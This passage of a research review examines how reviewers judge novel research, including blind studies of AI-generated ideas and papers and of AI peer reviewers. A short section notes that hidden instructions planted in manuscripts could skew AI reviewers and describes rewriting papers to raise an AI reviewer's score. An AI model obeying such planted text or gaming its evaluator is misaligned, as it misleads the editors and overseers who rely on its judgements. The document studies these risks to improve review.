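A real golden ticket may carry more information than a high score, because a reviewer who has only one might save it for a proposal they understand unusually well. Suppose a novel proposal deserves an 8, but three reviewers misread it and each give it a 5, while a fourth, who knows the method, gives it an 8. The average is 5.75, which may be too low even for a rule that funds runners-up, but the fourth reviewer could still get it funded with a golden ticket. No one seems to have compared the results of real tickets with those of other rules. The published study of Villum Fonden's programme relies on interviews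 and surveys.

Funding runners-up is a good remedy for ordinary bad luck. An analysis of Australian grants, cited by Wang, found that 59% of the 620 winners would sometimes have lost with different reviewers. Many proposals just below the funding cutoff must therefore be about as good as those just above it. But runners-up are chosen by the same average scores as the winners, so a proposal ranked far down the list because of a novelty penalty would still not be funded.

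### Rewarding disagreement

Many scientists would like funders to consider more than a proposal's average review score. For *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked 313 biomedical researchers to rank sets of four proposals, each with 30 invented review scores. Between proposals with the same average, the researchers tended to prefer the one whose reviewers disagreed more. They would accept an average score 0.1 points lower if the variance of the scores was one higher.

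For example, two of the proposals averaged 6.3 on a nine-point scale (9 is best), but one had a variance of 3.3 and the other 9.5. Both would rank near the middle of the study's proposals by average score, but ranking them by the researchers' preferences would move the first down to the 44th percentile and the second up to the 63rd. Applying these preferences to four sets of review scores would change about 5% of funding decisions, and applying the preferences of people closest to a proposal's topic would change about 10%.

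Researchers' preference for disagreement did not extend to proposals whose scores split into two opposing camps. In a separate experiment with 250 other researchers, those who had to cut a project from their list tended to cut one that divided reviewers. Only about 9% of the scientists contacted for the two experiments completed them, and the experiments measured scientists' preferences rather than which projects succeed.

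In the model, disagreement among reviewers contains no information about quality, because scores for all proposals of a given kind are equally noisy. Rewarding disagreement would still do little harm. With four reviewers and a bonus of 0.1 points per unit of variance, chance alone would typically make the bonus vary by about a quarter of a point, much less than the noise already in the average score.

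The rule would help undervalued novel work if such work also divided reviewers, but there was little sign of this in the medical-school competition or the journal records. Wang also tried choosing the rejected papers with the most varied scores. They did slightly better than a random draw, though the difference could be due to chance, and clearly worse than the runners-up. Evidence from ARPA-E, a US energy research agency, is more encouraging. Its programme directors choose projects themselves, and a study cited by Wang found that they favoured proposals that divided reviewers, with no significant loss in the projects' short-term performance.

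### Comparing novel work with novel work

If every reviewer misreads a novel proposal in the same way, it will have neither a lone supporter nor widely varied scores. It may also rank too low to enter a partial lottery. A funder could instead set aside some money for highly novel proposals and rank them only against each other. In the model, a penalty that falls equally on all of them would then cancel out, and four reviewers would order 69% of pairs correctly even with a reliability of 0.10.

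The funder would still have to decide which proposals are highly novel, and existing measures of novelty agree only a little. The penalty may also be larger for the most novel proposals in the group, so some of it could remain. The funder would also have to set the size of the budget on grounds other than scores, because scores can't show whether the novel group as a whole deserves more money than the conventional one.

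## Human experts judging research ideas and papers made by AI

Almost all the evidence so far concerns research by people. AI systems can produce thousands of ideas, describe them fluently and propose experiments they will never have to carry out, so the clues reviewers normally rely on may mislead them. Several teams have tested this by asking experts to judge AI-made work without telling them its source.

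### AI ideas that looked more novel

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research ideas from human experts with ideas from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They paid 49 researchers who study how computers process language to write one idea each within ten days. Every idea was about prompting, or finding better ways to word instructions to an LLM, and addressed one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias or factual errors.

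The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model much weaker than current ones. The system looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. For a third group, Si picked the best ideas from the same pool by hand.

An LLM then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and Si checked that the human ones kept their content. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling the rewritten human ideas from the AI ones. 79 researchers then wrote 298 blind reviews, scoring each idea from 1 to 10.

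| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

For the ideas that the system itself ranked, only the advantage in novelty held up in all three of the researchers' statistical tests. That advantage, 0.8 points, is less than half the typical spread of individual scores.

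The comparison was also uneven because, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out, the AI ideas were selected from a huge pool, while each person contributed just one. Most of the human authors thought of their idea on the spot and, on average, ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The result therefore shows that the best of many AI ideas looked more novel than a typical idea an expert wrote at short notice.

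These reviewers seem to have liked novelty. Their overall scores correlated at 0.73 with their novelty scores and at only 0.10 with their feasibility scores, though they may also have called an idea novel partly because they liked it. This result need not contradict the medical-school competition, where reviewers also rewarded moderate novelty and marked down only extreme novelty. The average scores here were near the middle of the scale, so few of the ideas can have seemed radical to reviewers.

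### How little the reviewers agreed

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers in half. They used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers of about 1,200 ICLR papers agreed 71.9% of the time.

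If scores follow bell curves and the second half's scores are split at their median, these figures imply correlations between the two halves of about 0.12 for the ideas and 0.43 for the papers. The correlation for ideas is close to the reliability of 0.10 used for unfamiliar work in the previous section's model, but the more likely cause here is that the reviewers had no results to look at. The estimate for ideas is also rough, because the top and bottom quarters contained only about 74 ideas.

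### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

The same team then recruited 43 researchers to carry out some of the ideas (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*). Each researcher worked on one project, for an average of 103 hours. The researchers chose their preferred topics, and the team randomly assigned each of them a human or an AI idea. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each researcher wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

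| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas scored higher afterwards, but with 19 human and 24 AI projects, that difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that the human ideas were better.

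Some of the fall probably reflects lucky first scores. Before anyone tried them, the 24 AI ideas averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for AI ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas had scored slightly below their own group's average. If we measure from the two group averages instead, the AI ideas' effectiveness scores still fall much more than the human ideas' scores, though the difference shrinks from 1.8 points to about 1.1.

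The fall in novelty scores is odd, because testing an idea does not make it less new. Disappointing results may have led reviewers to give lower scores on every measure. The second set of reviewers also spent longer on each review, an average of 53 minutes compared with 32, so they may have thought of more similar earlier work.

### Judging an idea before anyone tries it

An idea's initial scores barely predicted how its project would fare. The overall scores before and after correlated at −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. With so few projects, both results are compatible with a true correlation of 0.3. Noise in the first reviews also limits how high the correlation could be. If the scores from two halves of the reviewers correlate at 0.12, the combined scores have a reliability of about 0.21 and could not correlate much above 0.46 with any other measure.

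The written reviews help explain the gap. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the value of an idea was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Afterwards, nearly all reviewers discussed the results, and many noticed missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements that the first reviewers had overlooked.

Some AI proposals also promised more than anyone could deliver. One proposed recruiting native speakers and cultural experts to rate an LLM's answers, and a reviewer praised this as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project replaced these people with an automatic rating, which a later reviewer criticised. Six AI ideas had their human evaluation replaced in this way, while no human idea did. Removing those six from the analysis did not change the main result. Another AI proposal named a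 dataset that did not exist. Human authors have a reason to avoid such promises, because they may have to carry out the project themselves.

The gap may be a different size for current models, which may plan more realistically and make fewer errors about datasets. The study also covered only prompting research, where a project takes weeks rather than years. But reviewers have difficulty foreseeing results no matter who wrote the proposal, and their scores predicted little for human ideas too. In fields where AI systems can run the experiments, judges can increasingly ask for results instead of guessing at them.

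### Borrowed methods under new names

In the first Stanford study, reviewers scored novelty but did not search for copying. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume that AI-written research was plagiarised and to look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals that the researchers generated with the Stanford team's code, on topics the experts knew well. Four were example proposals from the Stanford paper, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that produces whole research papers.

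Experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted 4s and 5s as plagiarism and asked the earlier papers' authors to confirm the overlap.

The authors confirmed 12 cases among the 50 documents, or 24%. Including cases where nobody could reach the authors, the total was 18, or 36%. With a sample this small, the true rate of confirmed cases could plausibly be from 14% to 37%. The confirmed cases included two of the four Stanford examples and three of the ten papers by The AI Scientist.

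One of the Stanford examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to estimate how confident an LLM is in its answer. Its method matched the one in a 2023 paper part by part but used different terms, such as "resonance graph" for what the paper called a weighted adjacency matrix. The Stanford reviewers gave it an average overall score of 6, well above the average for AI ideas, and did not identify the source.

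Ordinary review could easily miss this kind of copying, because a reviewer who doesn't know the earlier paper has to find it, and a search for the proposal's invented terms won't turn it up. Tests of automatic checkers also suggest that finding the source is harder than recognising the copying. When Gupta and Pruthi gave two LLMs a deliberately plagiarised proposal together with its source, the models recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When the models had to search for the source themselves, they caught only 51% and 69% of cases.

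The experts did not search human proposals for borrowed methods, so the 24% figure doesn't show how much more often AI borrows than people do. People told to look for plagiarism may also find too much of it. In four cases, the researchers whose work was supposedly copied lowered an expert's score by two or more points. But the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources. Current models search the literature better than those of 2024, which could help them either avoid copying or find more to copy.

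Hidden borrowing leads reviewers to credit work as novel when it isn't, which is the opposite mistake from a novelty penalty. Adding reviewers helps only if one of them knows the source.

### AI-written papers that passed review

Reviewers have also judged complete papers written by AI. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, with the organisers' consent. The system came up with the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the text. The team chose which outputs to take forward at each stage, based on whether the ideas fitted the workshop, the code worked and the formatting was correct. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers at the workshop came from AI, but not which ones.

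One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned from the start. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the paper's title was "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization". It reported a method that did not work, which suited a workshop on negative results. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

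The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Random selection at a 70% rate would accept at least one of three papers 97% of the time, so having one accepted is weak evidence of quality. The team's own assessment was more informative. After reading the papers and code, team members judged one paper good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. They list underdeveloped ideas, faulty code and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures.

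A conference in October 2025 was open only to papers led by AI. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that three AI reviewers assessed each of the 253 complete submissions, and a human expert also read the 79 with the highest scores. The conference accepted 48, or 19%. That rate can't be compared with an ordinary conference's, because all the submissions were AI-led and AI reviewers decided which ones the human experts read.

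### Blind comparisons from 2026

AI proposals scored lower than human papers in the most recent comparison, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Eleven experienced reviewers assessed 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. Six models wrote the proposals with access only to literature from before 2026. Each document received two reviews, and the researchers converted the scores to a 0–100 scale.

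| | Human papers | AI proposals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 4.3 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 8.7 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 11.3 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 11.6 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 20.3 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | 10.9 |

Reviewers objected much less to how the proposals were written than to whether they would work. One old and weak model, Llama 4 Scout, lowers the averages. Without it, the AI proposals average 63.8 for presentation, slightly above the human papers, but only 53.3 for expected success.

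The comparison favours the human side in one respect, because published papers come only from projects that people finished, which leaves out the ideas they abandoned. The AI proposals were not filtered in this way. Most of the models were also small or inexpensive, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

The reviewers guessed that an AI had written the work in 86% of their reviews of AI proposals, but also in 39% of their reviews of human papers. In physics and astronomy, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) reports that four human reviewers correctly identified 79% of AI-written proposals and 72% of human-written ones. If reviewers mark work down because they suspect an AI wrote it, hiding the author's name won't prevent this. Neither comparison can distinguish that prejudice from a fair reaction to weaker proposals.

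Zhong and colleagues also asked whether AI proposals that resembled no 2026 paper were good ideas that people had overlooked. Reviewers rated the expected success of these proposals at 46.6, compared with 54.2 for AI proposals that did resemble a paper. The researchers conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker. They may well be right, but the scores would show the same pattern if reviewers marked proposals down for being novel. Only carrying out the unmatched proposals would show which explanation is right.

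Experts can compare AI systems more reliably than they can judge single ideas. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists made over 6,000 blind comparisons between pairs of AI ideas. When several experts judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. This is close to the Stanford figure but is a different measure, because experts could also call a pair a tie or say that both ideas were bad. A coefficient that corrects for chance was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

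The ranking of the systems barely changed when the researchers dropped half the experts at random. The new ranking correlated with the original at 0.98 on average. Averaging thousands of votes reduces individual noise, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the experts share. The researchers told the experts to judge novelty without looking anything up, so a system that skilfully reworded old methods could have ranked highly.

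### Was the enzyme system new?

A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it can be, even for specialists, to settle whether an AI's result is new. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that the company's AI model had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR was first known as an unexplained pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA and later became the basis of gene editing. The enzyme system has a similar layout and occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude took part in the search, and that a team in Copenhagen had been studying the same enzymes for four years.

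That team had not yet published its work but had shared it with Claude. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, as calling the result "essentially the same finding". Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

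Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, two groups may have found the same thing independently, which is common in science.

The two sides partly mean different things by "new". A result can be unpublished, as Anthropic's claim requires, and still be familiar to a laboratory that has studied it for years. A reviewer could not have found the Copenhagen work by searching journals. The two sides also disagree about how the discovery came about. Settling that would take records of what the scientists told Claude and what information the model had, because a description of the enzymes isn't enough. When the dispute began, nobody knew what the system does, so its importance is also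 still open.

### What could mislead reviewers

The most obvious danger is that fluent prose can mislead reviewers. People tend to take clear writing as a sign of clear thinking, which is somewhat justified for human papers. At the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, ratings of clarity were linked to later citations. A human author who writes carefully has often worked carefully too, but an LLM can describe a poor idea as smoothly as a good one.

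The first Stanford study controlled for style by rewriting every proposal, so better prose is unlikely to explain why the AI ideas seemed more novel. But it had no comparison group with the original wording, so it didn't measure how much style affects scores. The AI proposals were also about 30% longer, and rewriting would not remove any advantage from extra detail.

Unfamiliar combinations could raise or lower scores. If an AI system applies a statistical method to a problem in cell biology, a biologist may see the promise but miss a flaw in the statistics, much as outsiders in the medical-school competition gave higher scores than specialists. Or the biologist may mark the proposal down because nothing like it exists. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a small test of ideas that a system deliberately built from combinations researchers would be unlikely to think of. Ten raters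 reviewed ten ideas from each of four methods, with one review per idea, far too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Experts tested a related problem, old methods under new names, much more directly in the plagiarism study.

Uniform polish would do harm in a different way, because reviewers can't use tidy sections, a full experiment plan and confident claims to tell careful work from careless work when every submission has them. Gupta and Pruthi found that the titles of AI proposals on a topic were more similar to each other than the titles of human papers were, and that a simple program could tell the two kinds of title apart 94% of the time. This is evidence that AI proposals are alike in some respects, but not that the similarity misleads reviewers.

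To test directly how polish affects scores, researchers could take proposals whose results they already know, have an LLM rewrite half of them without changing the content, and randomly assign reviewers to the original or the polished version. If polish raised scores as much for failed projects as for successful ones, reviewers would be rewarding the writing. None of these studies made that comparison. A second experiment could keep the text the same and vary only whether reviewers are told that an AI wrote it.

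## Whether AI reviewers make judgements more reliable

AI systems now review papers as well as write them. They could make review more reliable by noticing more of a paper's faults, or by applying one standard to every paper so that acceptance depends less on who reviews it. Evidence that AI reviewers notice faults is growing quickly, but most of it concerns advice to authors rather than decisions about which work to accept.

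### AI reviews against well-paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the strongest case for AI review. It compares AI reviews with 134 reviews that experts wrote between 2019 and 2026 for rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help authors improve a draft before they send it to a journal. The reviews covered 124 manuscripts, and the experts did not know who the authors were. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality, so the AI reviews were compared with unusually good human ones.

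Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the experts' instructions and no tools, and once with a prompt written for the task and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews in pairs, judging each pair in both orders. A review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs each, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI.

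| | AI reviews | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs won, GPT-5.5 judging | 132 | 0 |
| Judgements won, former editors | 26 | 4 |
| Incorrect claims about the manuscript | 57 of 1,039 (5%) | 152 of 956 (16%) |

The error counts come from EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) and cover the AI reviews written without tools. GPT-5.5 did not consistently choose either option in the other two pairs.

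"Better" here meant more useful to an author. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 also compared the reviews in seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources, and the AI reviews led in all of them. Length and polish don't explain this lead, since it held among reviews of similar length and after an AI had rewritten the human reviews in its own style, as Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*.

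However, the editors had not read the manuscripts. Someone who sees only two reviews can tell which is more thorough, but not always which is right. The error count helps, but it covers only claims that the manuscript can refute, so it leaves out a reviewer's mistaken claim that an idea is unimportant or that someone else had it first.

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) lists other objections. Almost all the papers were quantitative, an AI drew up the areas for comparison, and the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. The sample is also small, with only thirty judgements by three people. Even if the judgements were independent, the true share of wins could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. King and Worthington disclose that they helped to create and run rapidPeer, although the results do not make the service look good.

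None of this makes it likely that the human reviews were really better. King and Worthington showed that an AI can write better feedback than a good expert, but they did not measure whether the papers improved, or whether an editor using the AI reviews would have accepted better papers.

### A conference and two journals

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of AI review at AAAI, a large AI conference. For its 2026 meeting, the conference added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The system wrote all the reviews in under a day, for less than $1 per paper. It gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers.

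In an optional survey, authors, reviewers and chairs gave 5,834 ratings of individual reviews. They rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, on a scale from −2 to 2, was 0.67 points for identifying technical errors. But they thought AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Among reviewers and chairs, 47% said the AI had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed something a human would probably have caught.

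The respondents knew which reviews came from AI, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. A bigger limitation is that every paper received an AI review, so the trial had no comparison group to show whether the reviews made decisions more consistent or more accurate. Only 14% of the reviewers and chairs said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, so any effect on decisions was probably modest.

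Two 2026 journal studies comparing human and AI reviews, both cited by King and Worthington, reached opposite results. For 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which came from AI. They preferred the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to the human ones on five of seven criteria. Both results could be right, because the first study examined the points reviewers raised and the second used editors' ratings.

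### Criticisms rated one at a time

A more demanding test is to have specialists assess each criticism in a review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

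On a score combining whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 60.0%, against 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. Two other models, from Anthropic and Google, did about as well as the top-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human did, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

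The format probably helped the AI reviewers. They could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to back them with quotations, while the human reviewers made nearly nine on average and followed no such rule. Submitting only the five best points raises a reviewer's average. When the team compared whole reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers work.

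The studies disagree about how often AI reviewers are wrong. Kim and colleagues and the AAAI respondents found AI reviews more error-prone than good human ones, while King and Worthington found them much less error-prone. King and Worthington used a newer model, which may explain the difference, but they also counted errors differently.

### Consistency without accuracy

AI reviewers can be more consistent than people. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imitated the NeurIPS experiments with four AI models from OpenAI and Google. Each model wrote reviews of conference papers, compared the papers in pairs and accepted the top 25%. Two runs of one model, or two models from one company, generally disagreed on fewer papers than the 23% that human reviewers disagreed on at NeurIPS in 2021. Models from different companies agreed less, and some pairs agreed less than if they had picked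 papers at random.

The researchers take this as strong evidence that AI gives a more reliable signal of quality. But running one model twice is more like asking the same reviewer twice than convening a second committee, because both runs will share any mistaken preference the model has. The poor agreement between some companies' models suggests that the judgements of at least one model in each of those pairs consistently reflected something other than quality.

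To illustrate this with the earlier model of reviewers' scores, suppose an AI's score is the sum of a paper's true quality, an error that the AI repeats on every run, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The repeated error varies from paper to paper as much as quality does. The human reviewers are as noisy as those at NeurIPS, but their errors are independent.

| Who scores the papers | Correlation between two such committees | Pairs in the right order |
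|---|---|---|
| Four human reviewers | 0.58 | 77% |
| One run of the AI | 0.96 | 74% |
| Unlimited runs of the AI, averaged | 1.00 | 75% |
| Four humans' average, averaged with one AI run | 0.86 | 81% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, repeated AI reviews agree almost perfectly but are slightly less accurate than reviews by humans, who disagree more with one another. Adding more AI runs barely helps because they repeat the same error, so the Spearman-Brown formula would badly overstate their benefit. Combining human and AI reviews is the most accurate option because their errors differ. The example shows why a drop in disagreement after a conference adopts AI review would not prove that its decisions had improved.

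### Leniency and middling scores

AI reviewers also tend to score papers generously. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) studied more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences, using word choice to estimate which texts an LLM had helped to write. At ICLR, reviews written with AI help scored ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher, which made it look as though AI reviewers favoured AI-assisted papers.

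Paper quality explained the difference. AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. Suppose reviewers with AI help add one point to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones. If 60% of AI-assisted papers are weak but only 25% of the others are, the average bonus is 0.6 points for the first group and 0.25 for the second. These averages are close to the real figures, even though the reviewers in this example don't favour AI-assisted papers.

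Sharma and colleagues also had LLMs write reviews on their own. The scores were too bunched together to separate good papers from bad ones. An editor could correct for an AI that scored every paper one point too high, but not for one that gave nearly every paper the same score. People who used an LLM but kept control of the review were much less lenient than LLMs working alone.

AI judges of research ideas also tend to be lenient. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 6,749 scientists to rate hypotheses that AI had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. Three AI models rated the hypotheses too. The models' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale, and telling them to use the extremes changed little. Their ratings never correlated with the scientists' above 0.35. The study's best-known finding, that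 AI rarely "says no", means that AI rarely proposes that something has no effect, not that it rarely rejects papers.

### Reviewers that authors can fool

AI reviewers can also be fooled, as Ananya (2026) describes in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. People can be fooled too, but a trick that works on one copy of an AI reviewer will probably work on every copy, whereas human reviewers may not all fall for the same one. The APRES paper warns that hidden instructions in a manuscript could skew an AI's evaluation.

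Honest authors can also write to please an AI reviewer. The APRES system rewrites a paper's text to raise the score an AI reviewer gives it, and is instructed not to change the results. Human experts preferred the rewritten version 79% of the time. But if every author does this, a good score will be weaker evidence of good research.

In one of King and Worthington's proposals, described by Turner, journals would publish an official review prompt, and authors would revise their papers against it before submitting. That could remove many ordinary faults early. It would also let authors keep revising a paper until it satisfied the AI reviewer, which is presumably one reason the proposal includes a second AI review with a secret prompt.

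### Checking whether an idea is new

AI seems well suited to searching for earlier work, since no human reviewer can read everything. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had two models search the literature and judge 415 small experiments that AI systems had proposed as follow-ups to seven recent papers.

| Label | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct from existing work | 387 | 298 |
| Close variant of existing work | 28 | 115 |
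| Equivalent to existing work | 0 | 2 |

One judge classified 93% of the experiments as new and the other 72%, although both used the same search tool. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.27.

That figure understates how much the judges agreed. Because GPT flagged four times as many experiments as Claude, the coefficient could not have exceeded about 0.31. The published numbers imply that GPT also flagged about 25 of the 28 experiments that Claude flagged. The judges therefore largely agreed about the clearest cases and differed over how similar an earlier study must be before an idea stops being new. Nobody knows which threshold was better, because no human experts labelled the experiments.

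Turning a search into a novelty score works less well. In *NoveltyScope*, Tian and Liang (2026) tested a system that compares a paper with earlier work and rates its novelty from 1 to 5. Across four versions, its average error against ratings derived from ICLR reviews ranged from 1.16 to 1.48 points. The 50 test papers were spread evenly over the five ratings, so a system that answered 3 every time would have had an average error of 1.2. Only the version with an error of 1.16 did better. The models were older and the reviewers' ratings were noisy, but the result is weak support for automatic novelty scores.

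An AI reviewer's judgement that an idea is old should carry more weight than its judgement that an idea is new, because the AI can name the earlier paper and an expert can read it. If the AI's search finds no match, the idea may still have appeared in a source that is unpublished or uses different terms.

Reports of errors can also be checked, since a reviewer can point to the faulty equation. In Kanke's study, another model planted one defect in each of ten completed experiments. A panel of three AI auditors caught eight of the defects and raised no false alarms on the original experiments. The untrained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial found between two and three of nine major errors, but they were reading medical papers rather than checking code and output, so the results aren't directly comparable.

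### Judging whether an idea matters

There is very little evidence that AI reviewers can judge the importance of an unfamiliar idea, and some reason to worry that they prefer familiar ones. In Kanke's study, AI judges ranked the proposed experiments by how worthwhile they seemed. They ranked obvious follow-ups higher, and picking at random would have put non-obvious experiments that went beyond the original paper first more often than the judges did. A penalty for novelty would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove there was one, because the obvious experiments may have been more worthwhile.

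Training an AI on expert opinion could pass on the experts' preferences. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on their scientists' ratings, and in biology it correctly predicted which of two ideas a scientist would find more novel 69% of the time. General-purpose AI judges were near chance. But the same scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than about whether it was novel. A model trained to predict which ideas they would adopt would learn these preferences too.

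Training AI reviewers on citations has a similar problem. The APRES system learned its review criteria by predicting how often other papers would cite a paper within 12 months. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that highly novel papers tend to be cited later than that, so a system trained this way could learn to mark them down.

No experiment has yet settled whether AI reviewers make judgements more reliable. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* calls for journals to run trials that measure how accurate decisions are, and how novel or risky work is treated, under AI review. Until such trials are run, AI reviewers' scores for the importance of a highly novel idea deserve no more trust than human reviewers' scores, and perhaps less.

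### When an AI also wrote the paper

Shared errors matter most when the author is also an AI. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in a draft and corrects 70 of them before submitting it. A reviewer who catches 70% of mistakes, regardless of which ones the author caught, would find 21 of the remaining 30. A second copy of the author's model might find almost none, because those 30 are the mistakes the model doesn't recognise. Its overall catch rate of 70% would then be no guide to how many of the paper's remaining mistakes it would find.

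If a model reinvents an old method because it doesn't know the source, a reviewer built on that model may not know it either, and may praise the method as original. A separate literature search would help, unless it misses the source for the same reason.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems make similar judgements. In Kanke's study, four leading models each proposed experiments in two set-ups, and for one paper all eight lists began with the same experiment. A model's ranking of its own experiments also agreed more with rankings by models from the same company than with rankings by other companies' models.

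*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* argues that human reviewers who read the same AI assessment can also make the same mistakes and overlook the same problems. It may therefore be better for an editor to give the assessment to only one of two reviewers. The other may do a slightly worse review without it but is more likely to notice something the AI missed.

Using a reviewer from a different company should also help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. The three AI reviewers that Kim and colleagues tested came from three different companies, and their criticisms still overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for human reviewers.

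## What this means for overseeing and grading AI research

If AI authors and AI reviewers make the same mistakes, human experts remain an important check on AI research. But human experts judge inconsistently and may share biases of their own, so it makes sense to save their judgement for questions that can't be settled any other way.

### What computers and experiments can check

| Kind of research | What a check can settle | What experts still have to judge |
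|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means, and whether it matters |
| Work towards a numerical target | Whether the number improved | Whether the number measures the right thing |
| Experiment | Whether a rerun or replication gives the same result | Design, interpretation and importance |
| Conceptual work | Very little, such as whether a cited source exists | Nearly everything |

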